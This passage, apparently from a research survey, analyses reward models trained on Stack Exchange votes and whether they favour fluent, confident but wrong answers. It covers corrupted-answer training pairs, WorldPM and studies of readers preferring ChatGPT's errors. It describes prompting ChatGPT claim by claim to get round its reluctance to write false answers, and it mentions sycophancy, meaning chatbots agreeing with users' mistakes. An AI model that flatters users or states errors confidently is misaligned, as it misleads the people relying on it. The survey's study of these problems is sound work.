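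| Relevant sources | ChatGPT's answer based on relevant passages | Its answer based on irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

The relevance pairs add off-topic answers, which a model trained only on votes hardly ever sees because everyone who answers a question on Stack Exchange is at least trying to answer it. For each question, the researchers found ten similar questions, which supplied about 40 off-topic answers. They sampled popular answers more often so that the model could not reject the off-topic ones just because they were short or badly written.

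Before training, human annotators checked samples of the constructed pairs, and the researchers dropped any kind of pair in which the intended winner won less than 70% of the time. ChatGPT's sourced answers beat its unsourced ones only 57% of the time, so the researchers dropped that comparison. But the sourced answers beat the lowest-voted human answers 89% of the time.

### Making a fluent wrong answer

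A truthfulness pair takes four steps:

1. ChatGPT answers a Stack Exchange question using passages found with Microsoft's search engine, Bing.
2. It lists the claims in the answer that someone could check.
3. It corrupts some of them by reversing their meaning, changing a number or substituting a related idea.
4. It rewrites the answer around the corrupted claims.

The last three steps happen in a single request. The researchers started from sourced answers because those answers contain more facts to corrupt. The model tended not to write false answers when asked directly, and working claim by claim got around this. They made corrupted answers for 50,000 questions.

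In one example, a user wanted an English equivalent of the saying "only iron can cut iron". The original answer was "it takes one to know one", and the corrupted one was "it takes one to know none". Another question was about the environmental harm of aluminium coffee pods. The corrupted answer listed benefits instead, and said that transporting the pods causes pollution "in a good way". A model could reject that answer for being incoherent without knowing anything about aluminium.

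People still missed many of the corruptions. Annotators preferred the sourced original to its corrupted version only 74.5% of the time. The sourced answers beat the top-voted human answers in 63% of comparisons before corruption, and still won 39% afterwards. Some of the corrupted answers' wins may be deserved, since a top-voted answer can itself be wrong, but annotators probably also lacked the knowledge to check specialised claims.

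The comparison between human answers and corrupted ones came out at 61%, below the researchers' cut-off, so the training data left out the pairs most like the problem on Q&A sites, in which a correct answer competes with a smoother wrong one. The cut-off makes sense for matching human preferences, but the pairs that people often get wrong are the most useful ones for training a model to prefer true answers.

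### Results with each kind of pair

The human judges compared answers to 500 research questions, such as how oil affects marine life. The answers came from seven systems or set-ups, and at least three judges saw each pair.

In a separate ranking test, the model had to find the top-voted answer to a Stack Exchange question among the other answers and about 40 off-topic ones. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gives that answer, multiplied by 100, so a model that always ranks it second would score 50. In a third test, the model received the search results and had to choose between ChatGPT's sourced and unsourced answers.

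| Training pairs (each row adds to the one above) | Agreement with judges | Stack Exchange ranking | Sourced answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% | 31.2 | 64.0% |
| + relevance | 34.2% | 64.3 | 53.9% |
| + sourcing | 56.5% | 65.5 | 69.5% |
| + truthfulness | not reported | 65.3 | 22.8% |
| + relevant sources | 65.9% | 65.8 | 73.7% |
| + thoroughness | 66.8% | 64.6 | 79.0% |

GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with the judges on 65.4% of pairs and rated 8.9% as ties. It therefore performed about as well as the full 220-million-parameter model.

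In the ranking test, GPT-4 scored 45.5 and StackLLaMA's reward model scored only 26.8, despite having about thirty times as many parameters as the Microsoft model. Sorting the answers by length scored 15.0. The relevance pairs account for almost all of the Microsoft model's improvement, and the truthfulness pairs made no difference. The off-topic answers in the test came from the same method as those in the relevance pairs, which gives an advantage to models trained on those pairs. StackLLaMA's low score shows that a reward model trained on votes can fail to detect that an answer belongs to another question, which is a serious fault but has little to do with confident error.

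On answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, StackLLaMA's reward model matched human preferences 56.1% of the time, the votes-only model 51.1%, and the full model 58.1%. Choosing the longer answer matched them 56.7% of the time.

### Unfamiliar style or a preference for error

A model that had learned nothing useful would agree with the judges about half the time. The votes-only model agreed 38.3% of the time, so it must have been rewarding something in the answers that the judges disliked, or penalising something they liked.

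Unfamiliar style is one strong candidate explanation for the votes-only model's errors. The model had learned from answers written by people, but machines had written all the answers in this test. The largest gain, 22 points, came when the sourcing pairs added machine-written answers to the training data, before the model had seen any corrupted answers. Rosset and colleagues attributed the votes-only model's faults to differences in style, noise in the votes and the lack of off-topic answers.

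The model's ranking of the seven systems fits this explanation. It ranked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, highest, with an average reciprocal rank of 0.67, where 1 means always first. GPT-4's answers scored 0.22, below the roughly 0.37 that a random order would give every system. Perhaps the older model wrote more like a forum user, but the researchers did not test that.

Factual errors also seem to have played only a small part in the judges' choices. They preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, and the votes-only model agreed with only 28% of their verdicts on these pairs. Yet judges flagged inaccuracies in just 4.4% of the GPT-4 answers and 5.6% of the ChatGPT answers. They complained much more often that ChatGPT's answers were too broad (46%, against 12% for GPT-4) or too narrow (37%, against 4%). The researchers also chose questions without a single right answer,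 so correctness could hardly be the main issue. Judges may have missed some errors, as the annotators did with the corrupted answers, but errors they missed can't explain their preferences.

So most of the failure on this test probably comes from unfamiliar style. The test doesn't show that votes had taught the model to prefer error, but it can't rule that out either. A more direct test would compare the votes-only model's scores for true answers and their corrupted versions. About equal scores would mean the model can't detect the errors, and higher scores for the corrupted answers would mean it rewards them. The researchers set aside 2,000 questions with corrupted answers for testing, but they reported accuracy only on the sourcing, relevant-sources and thoroughness pairs.

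### A side effect of the corrupted answers

The fall to 22.8% means that, after training on the truthfulness pairs, the model preferred the unsourced answer 77% of the time when it was given the sources. Giving it the search results lowered the sourced answer's score by an average of 0.38. The model's ranking of the seven systems also moved further from the judges' preferences. The average reciprocal rank of GPT-4's answers fell from 0.47 to 0.32, and that of text-davinci-003's answers rose from 0.24 to 0.41.

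One possible cause is that every corrupted answer began as a sourced one. If corrupted answers kept their citations and phrases from the passages, the model could have learned to treat these as signs of a wrong answer. The new pairs did improve the model's accuracy at rejecting answers based on irrelevant sources, from 54.5% to 87.7% with the passages shown.

The researchers next added pairs with many good answers that cited relevant passages, which repaired the damage. Accuracy at choosing the sourced answer rose to 73.7%, and GPT-4's average reciprocal rank rose to 0.69. But this worked only when the model was given the passages. Without them, its accuracy kept falling as the researchers added pairs, from 76.4% before the truthfulness pairs to 53.4% in the full model.

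The final 66.8% is therefore hard to attribute to the truthfulness pairs. Agreement with the judges rose by 9.4 points over the two stages that added truthfulness and relevant-sources pairs, but the ranking results suggest that most of the gain came from the relevant-sources pairs.

### Giving the wrong answer the better style

Another limitation is that corrupting an answer changes its facts but mostly leaves its tone alone, so the true and false answers sound about equally sure. Like the experts' comparisons in the previous section, such pairs don't directly discourage the model from favoring confident wording.

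In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built pairs in which the wrong answer usually had the more attractive style. For 3,062 of their 8,504 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a question that resembled the original but had a different meaning, then answered it. They used that answer as the wrong answer to the original question and took the correct one from a weaker model or an existing dataset.

For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. One sample answer described the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was wrong. The researchers also discarded pairs that two existing models both judged correctly, since these were too easy to teach much. The checks removed about 60% of the generated answers. A model has to give correctness more weight than style to fit the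 labels on the remaining pairs.

Park and colleagues trained a reward model on the new pairs and some older data, then blended its parameters with those of an existing reward model. On RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7% on difficult conversations and from 86.4% to 90.6% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 97.2% on ordinary conversations. Some of these changes may come from the blending rather than the new pairs.

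The researchers also wrote small tests for particular biases. When the wrong answer was longer, the blended model chose correctly in 14 of 17 cases, up from 7. When the wrong answer repeated familiar knowledge that didn't fit the question, it chose correctly in 7 of 12 cases, down from 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that correcting one bias can worsen another. The researchers warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and recommend using theirs only alongside other data. GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong answers, so a model trained on these pairs alone might learn to reject anything that sounds like GPT-4.

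### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method meant to prevent such shortcuts. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible.

Crome also uses ties. It places two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and trains the reward model to give them equal scores. With a score difference of d, the loss for a tie is

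−½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)],

which is smallest when d is 0. If one answer is firm and the other hedged, the tie pushes the model to ignore the difference. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken misleading cues from those that strengthen the right ones, and puts Crome in the latter group, but the ties clearly aim at the former. They may not fully succeed. A model could learn to ignore confidence only in off-topic answers and still reward it in answers that fit the question.

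Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5% with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and Bradley-Terry training. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions, reached 83.5%. But RRM did better in the difficult conversation category, scoring 69.2% compared with 65.8% for Crome and 58.9% for an ordinary reward model.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with GPT-4 as the judge. With N = 4, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's choice won 14%. With N = 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. The gap widened because there were fewer ties. At both values of N, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, so it didn't become better at resisting misleading answers, relative to the ordinary model, as N grew.

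### Training the language model directly

Developers can also use such pairs without a separate preference model. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), they train the language model itself to make the better answer of each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) added corrupted answers written to be "fluent, confident, and plausible". They also swapped the labels of pairs in which a false answer had been labelled better than a true one, and required a larger margin whenever a pair contained one true and one false answer.

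Ordinary DPO raised the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of the seven models tested, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% for Qwen2-7B. The new method lowered that model's rate to 8.2%. Its largest improvement was in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% before any of this training to 8.4%. The smaller of the two Gemma models still got slightly worse, going from 9.8% to 11.6%.

These results support the idea that ordinary preference labels can make a model less truthful, although the labels came from human and machine judges rather than Q&A votes. The results are weaker than they look because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers as true or false and graded the final models, so any consistent errors it makes would affect both. On a different set of prompts, the error rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. But on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with its own answer key,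 the largest model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

### Planted errors and natural ones

All of these methods work only if the planted error really is an error. In formal logic, a computer can check this. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, started from a correct chain of reasoning, inserted a false step and recalculated every later step as if the false one were true, so the rest of the chain followed from the mistake, unlike the muddled answer about coffee pods. For most kinds of error, a theorem prover confirmed that the false step didn't follow from the steps before it.

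They used these chains to train reward models that score individual steps. When a Llama model wrote eight solutions to each logic problem and the reward model picked one, the average score rose from 52.8% to 59.1%. In mathematics, the score for locating errors rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still low. The method also needs problems that someone can write in formal logic, which excludes most questions on a Q&A site.

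Planted errors may also be easier to spot than mistakes that nobody intended. The factual part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes wrong answers that models gave naturally and others from models told to include subtle errors. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A model that learns to reject "it takes one to know none" may still give a high score to Java code that prints "1000.0 kB", or to a certificate fix that makes the error message go away.

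## WorldPM: fifteen million pairs of forum votes

If votes alone could teach a model to recognise mistakes, developers would have less need to plant errors. The best evidence that they can comes from WorldPM, a set of preference models that researchers at Fudan University and Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, trained on Stack Exchange votes in 2025. The more votes Wang and colleagues used, the better the models became at rejecting answers with inserted errors, which one would not expect of models that simply inherit voters' mistakes. But the tests did not cover obsolete answers or confident wording, and some of the votes may well have favoured wrong answers.

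### Choosing and labelling the votes

The researchers first compared votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, a general Q&A site, by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model did best on all five groups of tests, scoring 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on votes about mathematics did almost as well, even at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer in ordinary conversation.

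For the 15 million pairs in its main experiment, WorldPM counted acceptance as one extra upvote. An accepted answer with three net votes therefore ties with an unaccepted one with four, and the two form no pair. When the vote counts are far apart, acceptance doesn't change which answer is preferred. Anthropic's 2021 rule gave acceptance about the same weight as doubling the votes.

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with leads of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes, and saw no large differences, so even leads of one or two votes seem worth learning from. The narrowest leads gave the worst score on RewardBench (79.9%, against about 85% for the others) but the best on RM-Bench (75.2%, falling to 71.1% for the widest). RM-Bench includes factual errors, faulty code and wrong mathematics, so a bigger lead doesn't seem to make a label more accurate. That fits the earlier evidence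 that exposure and early votes can widen a lead.

The researchers then trained language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters with the Bradley-Terry loss, using each pair only once. After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's loss suddenly dropped. They call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. The drop happened late in a single run, so it is hard to know whether it would happen again in another.

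### Three groups of tests

| Group | Why one answer counts as worse | Effect of more training votes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | It contains an inserted factual error, or reads well but is off-topic, incomplete or otherwise faulty | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Objective | It fails a check against a known solution, in coding, mathematics, knowledge or following instructions | Consistent improvement only in the 72-billion-parameter model |
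| Subjective | People or GPT-4 liked it less | No steady improvement at any size |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a *power law*, meaning it fell by roughly the same percentage each time the training data doubled. WorldPM reached about 90% accuracy on two of the three tests, the one with the inserted factual errors and OffsetBias (the set of attractive but wrong answers described in the previous section).

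The smallest model did not improve on the objective tests. The middle one improved slightly on one coding test and on following instructions, but got worse on another coding test and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The largest improved on all six tests. Three sizes are too few to show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the change happens, or whether it is sudden.

These results are good evidence that the votes contain a usable signal about correctness. A likely explanation is that a large language model has already learned many facts from its training text, and training on the votes leads it to use those facts when it scores an answer. If correct answers win clearly more often than they lose, a model that can recognise them will predict votes better by favouring them. A small model can't recognise them on hard questions, so it relies on simpler clues.

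The judges in the subjective tests were trained annotators, GPT-4 and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers suspected that Arena visitors and GPT-4 liked long, heavily formatted answers, while WorldPM was learning to ignore length and formatting. They tested this by adding a correction for both to the model's scores. The largest model then did better than the middle one on the human judgements, but neither improved steadily with more votes, which the researchers leave unexplained. Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the description published with the model, suggests that subjective verdicts average many qualities, and that a model may get better at predicting some while getting worse at others. That may be right, but the explanation is so general that it would fit almost any flat result.

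### Length first, content later

The researchers tracked how answer length affected the model's choices during training, which is the closest they came to observing a bias fade. They split the Stack Exchange test pairs into those where voters preferred the longer answer and those where voters preferred the shorter one. Early in training, the model agreed with voters on 82% of the first group but only 57% of the second. A model that chose by length alone would have scored 100% and 0%, so this one had already learned to use something besides length.

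With more training, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same while accuracy on the second slowly rose. Longer answers win more often than shorter ones on Stack Exchange, so favouring them is an easy way to reduce the loss at first. To reduce it further, the model has to learn what makes a shorter answer sometimes win.

The model's choices correlated more strongly with length than the voters' choices did. This doesn't quite establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the model relied too much on length. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and a model can detect no other difference between the answers. It will be right most often if it always picks the longer one. Its choices then correlate perfectly with length, while the voters' choices have a correlation of only 0.2. Better evidence of overreliance is that the model's correlation with length tended to fall with more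 data and more parameters, presumably because the model had learned to use other differences between answers.

In other preference models, this kind of uncertainty can't fully explain the reliance on style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked. Those models were not trained on forum votes, but they show that a preference model can favor a feature more strongly than its human judges do, or even favor one they dislike.

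WorldPM's improvement also carried over to best-of-N selection. The researchers generated 256 answers to each question and used the preference model to pick one. The picked answers became shorter on average as the preference model trained on more votes, and those picked by the largest model were shorter than those picked by the middle-sized one. Selection can magnify a small bias, so the drop in length bias here is encouraging too.

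The same need not happen with confident wording. More votes can stop a model from relying on length when voters don't, but they preserve any preference that voters really have, such as the one for confident errors in the first section's invented example. More votes would therefore help a model avoid rewarding confident errors only if voters themselves give correctness more weight than confidence.

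### A wrong proof that a person preferred

In one example from Wang and colleagues, WorldPM rejected a confident error that a person had chosen. A Chatbot Arena user asked for a proof or disproof of this statement: for all integers a, b, c and d, if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d.

The statement is false. If a = 2, b = 4, c = 3 and d = 9, then a divides b and c divides d, but a + c = 5 does not divide b + d = 13. One chatbot gave this counterexample. The other answered that the statement was true, with a short argument about absolute values that included the word "certainly" and a faulty step. The user chose the wrong proof. WorldPM scored it −1.84 and the correct answer 0.76, a difference of 2.6, which corresponds to a 93% chance that the user would choose the correct answer.

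In a second example, a user wanted a short browser script that copies the text of a link. The user chose code that could not work because it looked for a page element that doesn't exist. WorldPM scored the working script 2.08 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 89% chance that it would be preferred.

In both cases, though, the correct answer was also longer and better laid out. WorldPM may have scored it higher for its algebra or for its worked examples and clear headings. The researchers also picked these cases to illustrate errors in human judgements, so they don't show how often the model avoids rewarding a confident error. A better test would match the wrong proof to the correct one in length and layout, then vary how certain each sounds.

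An example in Qwen's description of the model, which compares two replies to a request for tips on sleeping better, has a similar problem. One reply lists three sensible habits. The other suggests going to bed earlier or taking some pills, adds a "maybe", and ends with "idk". WorldPM scored the first 2.27 points higher. The second reply gives worse advice and is also shorter, sloppier and less certain, so its lower score is weak evidence of how the model treats uncertainty. None of the WorldPM experiments held an answer's content fixed while changing its confidence.

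The tests also did not cover outdated answers. The coding tests consist mainly of short, self-contained problems whose solutions seldom depend on the version of a library. A model could do well on them and still score a popular Python 2 answer above a current one. Most of the wrong answers in the tests also came from language models, not from forum users.

### Filtering the votes

Early in the project, the researchers assumed that forum votes were very noisy and tried to clean them. They scored the answers with an existing reward model, Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, and removed every pair in which the answer with more votes scored lower. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on the remaining pairs.

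| Training votes | Objective tests | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Quora, filtered | 62.9% | 85.4% | 74.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 64.1% | 84.9% | 73.5% |

Filtering greatly improved the Quora model, bringing it to about the level of the Stack Exchange model, which barely improved. WorldPM attributes this to stricter quality control on Stack Exchange. That may be right, since moderators there remove many poor answers, but filtering also makes any set of votes agree with the reward model used to filter it. The two models may score alike partly because their training votes now reflect the same reward model's preferences.

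A larger trial with two million Stack Exchange pairs gave similar results. Filtering with either Qwen's reward model or Athene-70B raised the objective score from 63.2% to 65.1%, and keeping only pairs that passed both filters raised it to 65.5%. Qwen's model scored 72.8% and Athene-70B scored 70.5%, so most of their advantage didn't pass to the new model. Removing bad labels can't add knowledge that the remaining pairs lack, and a 7-billion-parameter model may be too small to learn it anyway.

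### The pairs that the filter rejected

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the rejected pairs alone, keeping the voters' labels. They sorted all the pairs by the filter's score for the voters' favourite minus its score for the other answer.

| Filter's lead for the voters' favourite | Objective tests | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10 | 64.6% | 85.4% |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | 64.8% | 85.7% |
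| 0.7 to 1.6 | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| 0 to 0.7 | 62.4% | 84.5% |
| −1.6 to 0 (rejected) | 36.0% | 20.3% |
| −10 to −1.6 (rejected) | 35.0% | 15.8% |

A model trained on the rejected pairs chose the correct answer on the objective tests only 35 or 36% of the time, well below chance. Reversing all its choices would give 64 or 65%, about the same as the models trained on approved pairs. Random labels would not have this effect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on completely random labels scored near chance, with 53% on RewardBench and 45% on RM-Bench. The rejected pairs must therefore teach the model some consistent preference that leads it away from correct answers.

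The researchers think the rejected votes are genuine preferences, and that a developer who removes them replaces the voters' judgement with a reward model's. They recommend keeping all the votes and letting a large model find what the apparent contradictions have in common. Qwen likewise argues in its description of the model that forum voting has "its own rationality", even if no individual can see the pattern.

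The other reading is that many of these votes favoured wrong answers. The objective tests have answer keys, so 35% reflects more than a difference in taste. A vote can also be genuine and still be wrong, as when many users upvoted Lundblad's Java code because they liked it.

The way the filter selected these pairs prevents a firm conclusion, because selection alone can turn random votes into labels with a consistent direction. If voters chose at random between two equally good answers in each of a thousand pairs, the filter would still score one answer higher in each pair, perhaps for its structure or completeness, and about 500 of the votes would go against it. A model trained on those 500 pairs would learn to prefer disorganised or incomplete answers and would do badly on tests where the filter does well, even though no voter had made a mistake.

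The rejected pairs probably include near ties, votes for wrong answers, and votes for good answers that the filter underrated. Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs the filter removed. The small gain on the objective tests after filtering is consistent with either a few harmful labels or a larger number whose effects mostly average out.

To find out, someone would have to judge a random sample of the rejected pairs independently, for instance by running the code. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They found the pairs of answers on which any two of ten reward models disagreed most, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 decide each case. One model that ranked much higher on RewardBench 2 came last, agreeing with the judge on only 24.9% of its disputed pairs. A high benchmark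 score therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter is right when voters disagree with it. For forum votes, a language model would be a risky judge because it might share the filter's biases.

### Is there a pattern in the votes?

A more recent paper, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim that forum votes follow a pattern people find hard to describe. It compares models that predict human choices in seven fields, including votes and acceptances on Stack Overflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange. Some models used only stated criteria, such as whether every step of a proof follows, while others also learned directly from the texts. In mathematics, the models that also learned from the texts picked the asker's accepted answer 6.7 percentage points more often. The comparison adjusted for features unrelated to quality,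 so the difference is unlikely to come only from things like length.

They also wrote programs to check the correctness of mathematical answers, but these hardly predicted acceptance. The programs scored at most 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.65 for the stated criteria. Askers may still care about correctness, since informal proofs are hard for a program to check, and one of the most predictive stated criteria was that an argument have airtight steps and no hidden assumptions. But the result does show that a developer can't easily clean such labels with automatic checks. A hidden pattern in people's choices might be good judgement that is hard to put into words, or a liking for a certain tone.

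Developers can also reduce the influence of doubtful pairs without relying on a reward model to assess them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) gave each training pair a weight and adjusted the weights to make the finished model better at predicting a small set of trusted judgements. Pairs that made these predictions worse were given less weight.

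They tried this on about 156,000 Chatbot Arena votes, using 6,796 trusted pairs in science, mathematics and coding. On new pairs of the same kind, the weights reduced the loss by 15%, from about 0.68 to 0.578. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69. The best method that only discarded pairs reached 0.619. Nobody appears to have tried this on Stack Exchange votes. The benefit there would also depend on the trusted set, since pairs that teach a model to favour obsolete code lose weight only if the trusted judgements include examples of such code.

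### Size or better data?

Other studies report different gains from larger reward models. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from ordinary chatbot conversations and reports that the 8-billion-parameter model consistently beat the 4-billion one. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models that output a single score, as WorldPM does, gained little even at 70 billion parameters. Models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict improved much more with size.

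*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relied on curation instead, using 26 million selected pairs for training. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 68.8% on a test of picking the best of several answers, while an older Skywork model with 27 billion scored 61.5%. But in the contest run by Luo and colleagues, a model from the V2 series came last and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model came first, so the benefit of curation depends heavily on the test.

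Comparisons between published reward models mix the effects of size and data. WorldPM shows the effect of size more clearly because it trained models of three sizes on the same votes. Its results suggest that size matters most when choosing the right answer requires knowledge of the subject, which is also when readers are most likely to miss a confident error.

### After further training

Qwen recommends training WorldPM further on purpose-made judgements before using it. The researchers did this with three datasets and compared each resulting model with one of the same size that had not first been trained on the forum votes. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models without the votes, then with them, after a correction for style.

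| Later training data | Inserted factual errors | OffsetBias | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 81.0% → 82.2% | 83.1% → 89.8% | 60.8% → 69.3% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 80.2% → 79.5% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 67.3% → 70.2% |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 85.7% → 84.5% | 87.9% → 87.5% | 72.2% → 73.5% |

The votes helped most when the later dataset was small. They made little difference to the final model's score on inserted factual errors, even though WorldPM had scored about 90% on these before the later training. The purpose-made judgements seem to have weakened a useful ability the model had learned from votes. Later training can evidently change what a model has learned from them, but developers can't assume it will remove only what was harmful.

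The researchers also used WorldPM in RLHF. They trained two reward models on the same in-house judgements, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter language model. Starting from WorldPM raised the language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on coding and from 70.3 to 71.4 on open questions. A language model judged the answers in the in-house tests, which followed the method of Arena Hard, so the gains don't necessarily mean fewer errors.

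Researchers outside the Qwen team have also tested the UltraFeedback version in RLHF. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with four other ordinary reward models and with their own, POLAR, which scores an answer by its similarity to a reference answer. They used each to train four language models and measured the results on 20 benchmarks. WorldPM had the best average of the five ordinary reward models for every language model, but POLAR did better still. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 47.4 to 49.6 with WorldPM and to 56.3 with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR, though POLAR had the advantage of being given a good answer to each question.

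WorldPM's rewards left two of the four language models almost unchanged on tests of knowledge and made the other two slightly worse, with Qwen2.5-7B falling from 62.0 to 59.5 and Qwen2.5-32B from 71.1 to 69.1. Most of the other ordinary reward models caused larger falls, while POLAR raised both scores. The falls can't be attributed to forum votes in particular, because this version of WorldPM was also trained on UltraFeedback. But they show that a reward model can be good at spotting planted errors without making a language model more knowledgeable.

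## Wrong machine-written answers that readers prefer

Experiments with machine-written answers address the question more directly than the studies of Stack Exchange votes, which did not measure how confident an answer sounded, or the WorldPM tests, which did not vary it. Researchers can ask readers why they chose an answer and can compare a model's answers before and after training. In these experiments, people usually preferred correct answers but also chose many well-written wrong ones. A partial replication contradicted one of the main results, which weakens the evidence that training makes wrong answers more convincing.

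### ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Who Answers It Better?*, put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT and checked the answers by hand. They judged 52% of the answers incorrect and 77% verbose, because these repeated themselves or included material the asker didn't need. (The preliminary version counts 248 correct answers and 259 incorrect ones, which adds up to only 507. The second number is probably a misprint for 269, which would fit both the total and the 52%.)

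The researchers compared ChatGPT's answer to each question with the accepted answer. They also consulted documentation and tutorials, and could count an answer as correct even if it differed from the accepted one. This reduces the risk that they marked an up-to-date answer wrong because the accepted one was outdated.

Conceptual errors appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers, such as listing the benefits of a programming technique when the asker wanted to know how to use it. About 36% contained a false statement and 28% contained faulty code. Only 2% of the code errors were mistakes of syntax, which a computer reports at once. Most were faulty logic (48%) or misuse of a library (39%), and a reader could easily miss these without running the code.

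The 52% error rate is now out of date. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of 21 questions that the free version had answered wrongly, it got 6 right. If GPT-4 also got right everything that the free version did, its error rate would have been about 37%. Current models are far more accurate than either, but the study is still useful as evidence of how readers deal with errors.

### What twelve programmers preferred

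Kabir and colleagues asked eleven students and one software engineer to compare ChatGPT's answers with the accepted ones, without telling them which was which. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions used. Participants had 20 minutes and could search the web and read documentation, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant compared answers to about five questions, for a total of 56 comparisons.

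Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to identify the wrong answer 39% of the time. The preliminary version's abstract gives the preference rate as 39%, apparently by mistake. Its results section and the final version, published in 2024, both report the figures given here.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong, but this is weak evidence that the errors attracted them. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 63% of its preferred answers would have been wrong if participants had ignored correctness. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the gap between 63% and 77% is three answers.

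Participants cared about correctness but misjudged it fairly often. Ten of the twelve named it as a main reason for their preferences, and on a five-point scale they rated the human answers 4.4 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.2. When asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing its errors.

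Four of the twelve participants liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured prose, and one participant said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Two others preferred the casual tone of the human answers. Participants correctly identified the machine-written answer 81% of the time, so their opinions of AI may also have affected their choices.

### Fewer hedges

In a separate analysis, Kabir and colleagues compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and scored 13% higher on a measure of confident or influential language. Words that express certainty, such as "always", were no more common than in the human answers. ChatGPT's firmer tone therefore seems to come more from hedging less than from adding emphasis, though the researchers did see phrases like "this will certainly fix it".

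The study did not compare the tone of right and wrong answers, or test whether the missing hedges affected anyone's choice. ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in length, structure and politeness, and participants mostly cited these qualities when explaining their choices. The study shows that readers can prefer a confident error, but it can't show how much the confidence contributed.

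### Which qualities people reward

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated whether human preferences encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared for Anthropic, and had GPT-4 rate each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then fitted the formula

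P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight people in effect gave the feature. The example in the first section used the same calculation with invented weights for correctness and confidence, but here the weights are estimated from real choices.

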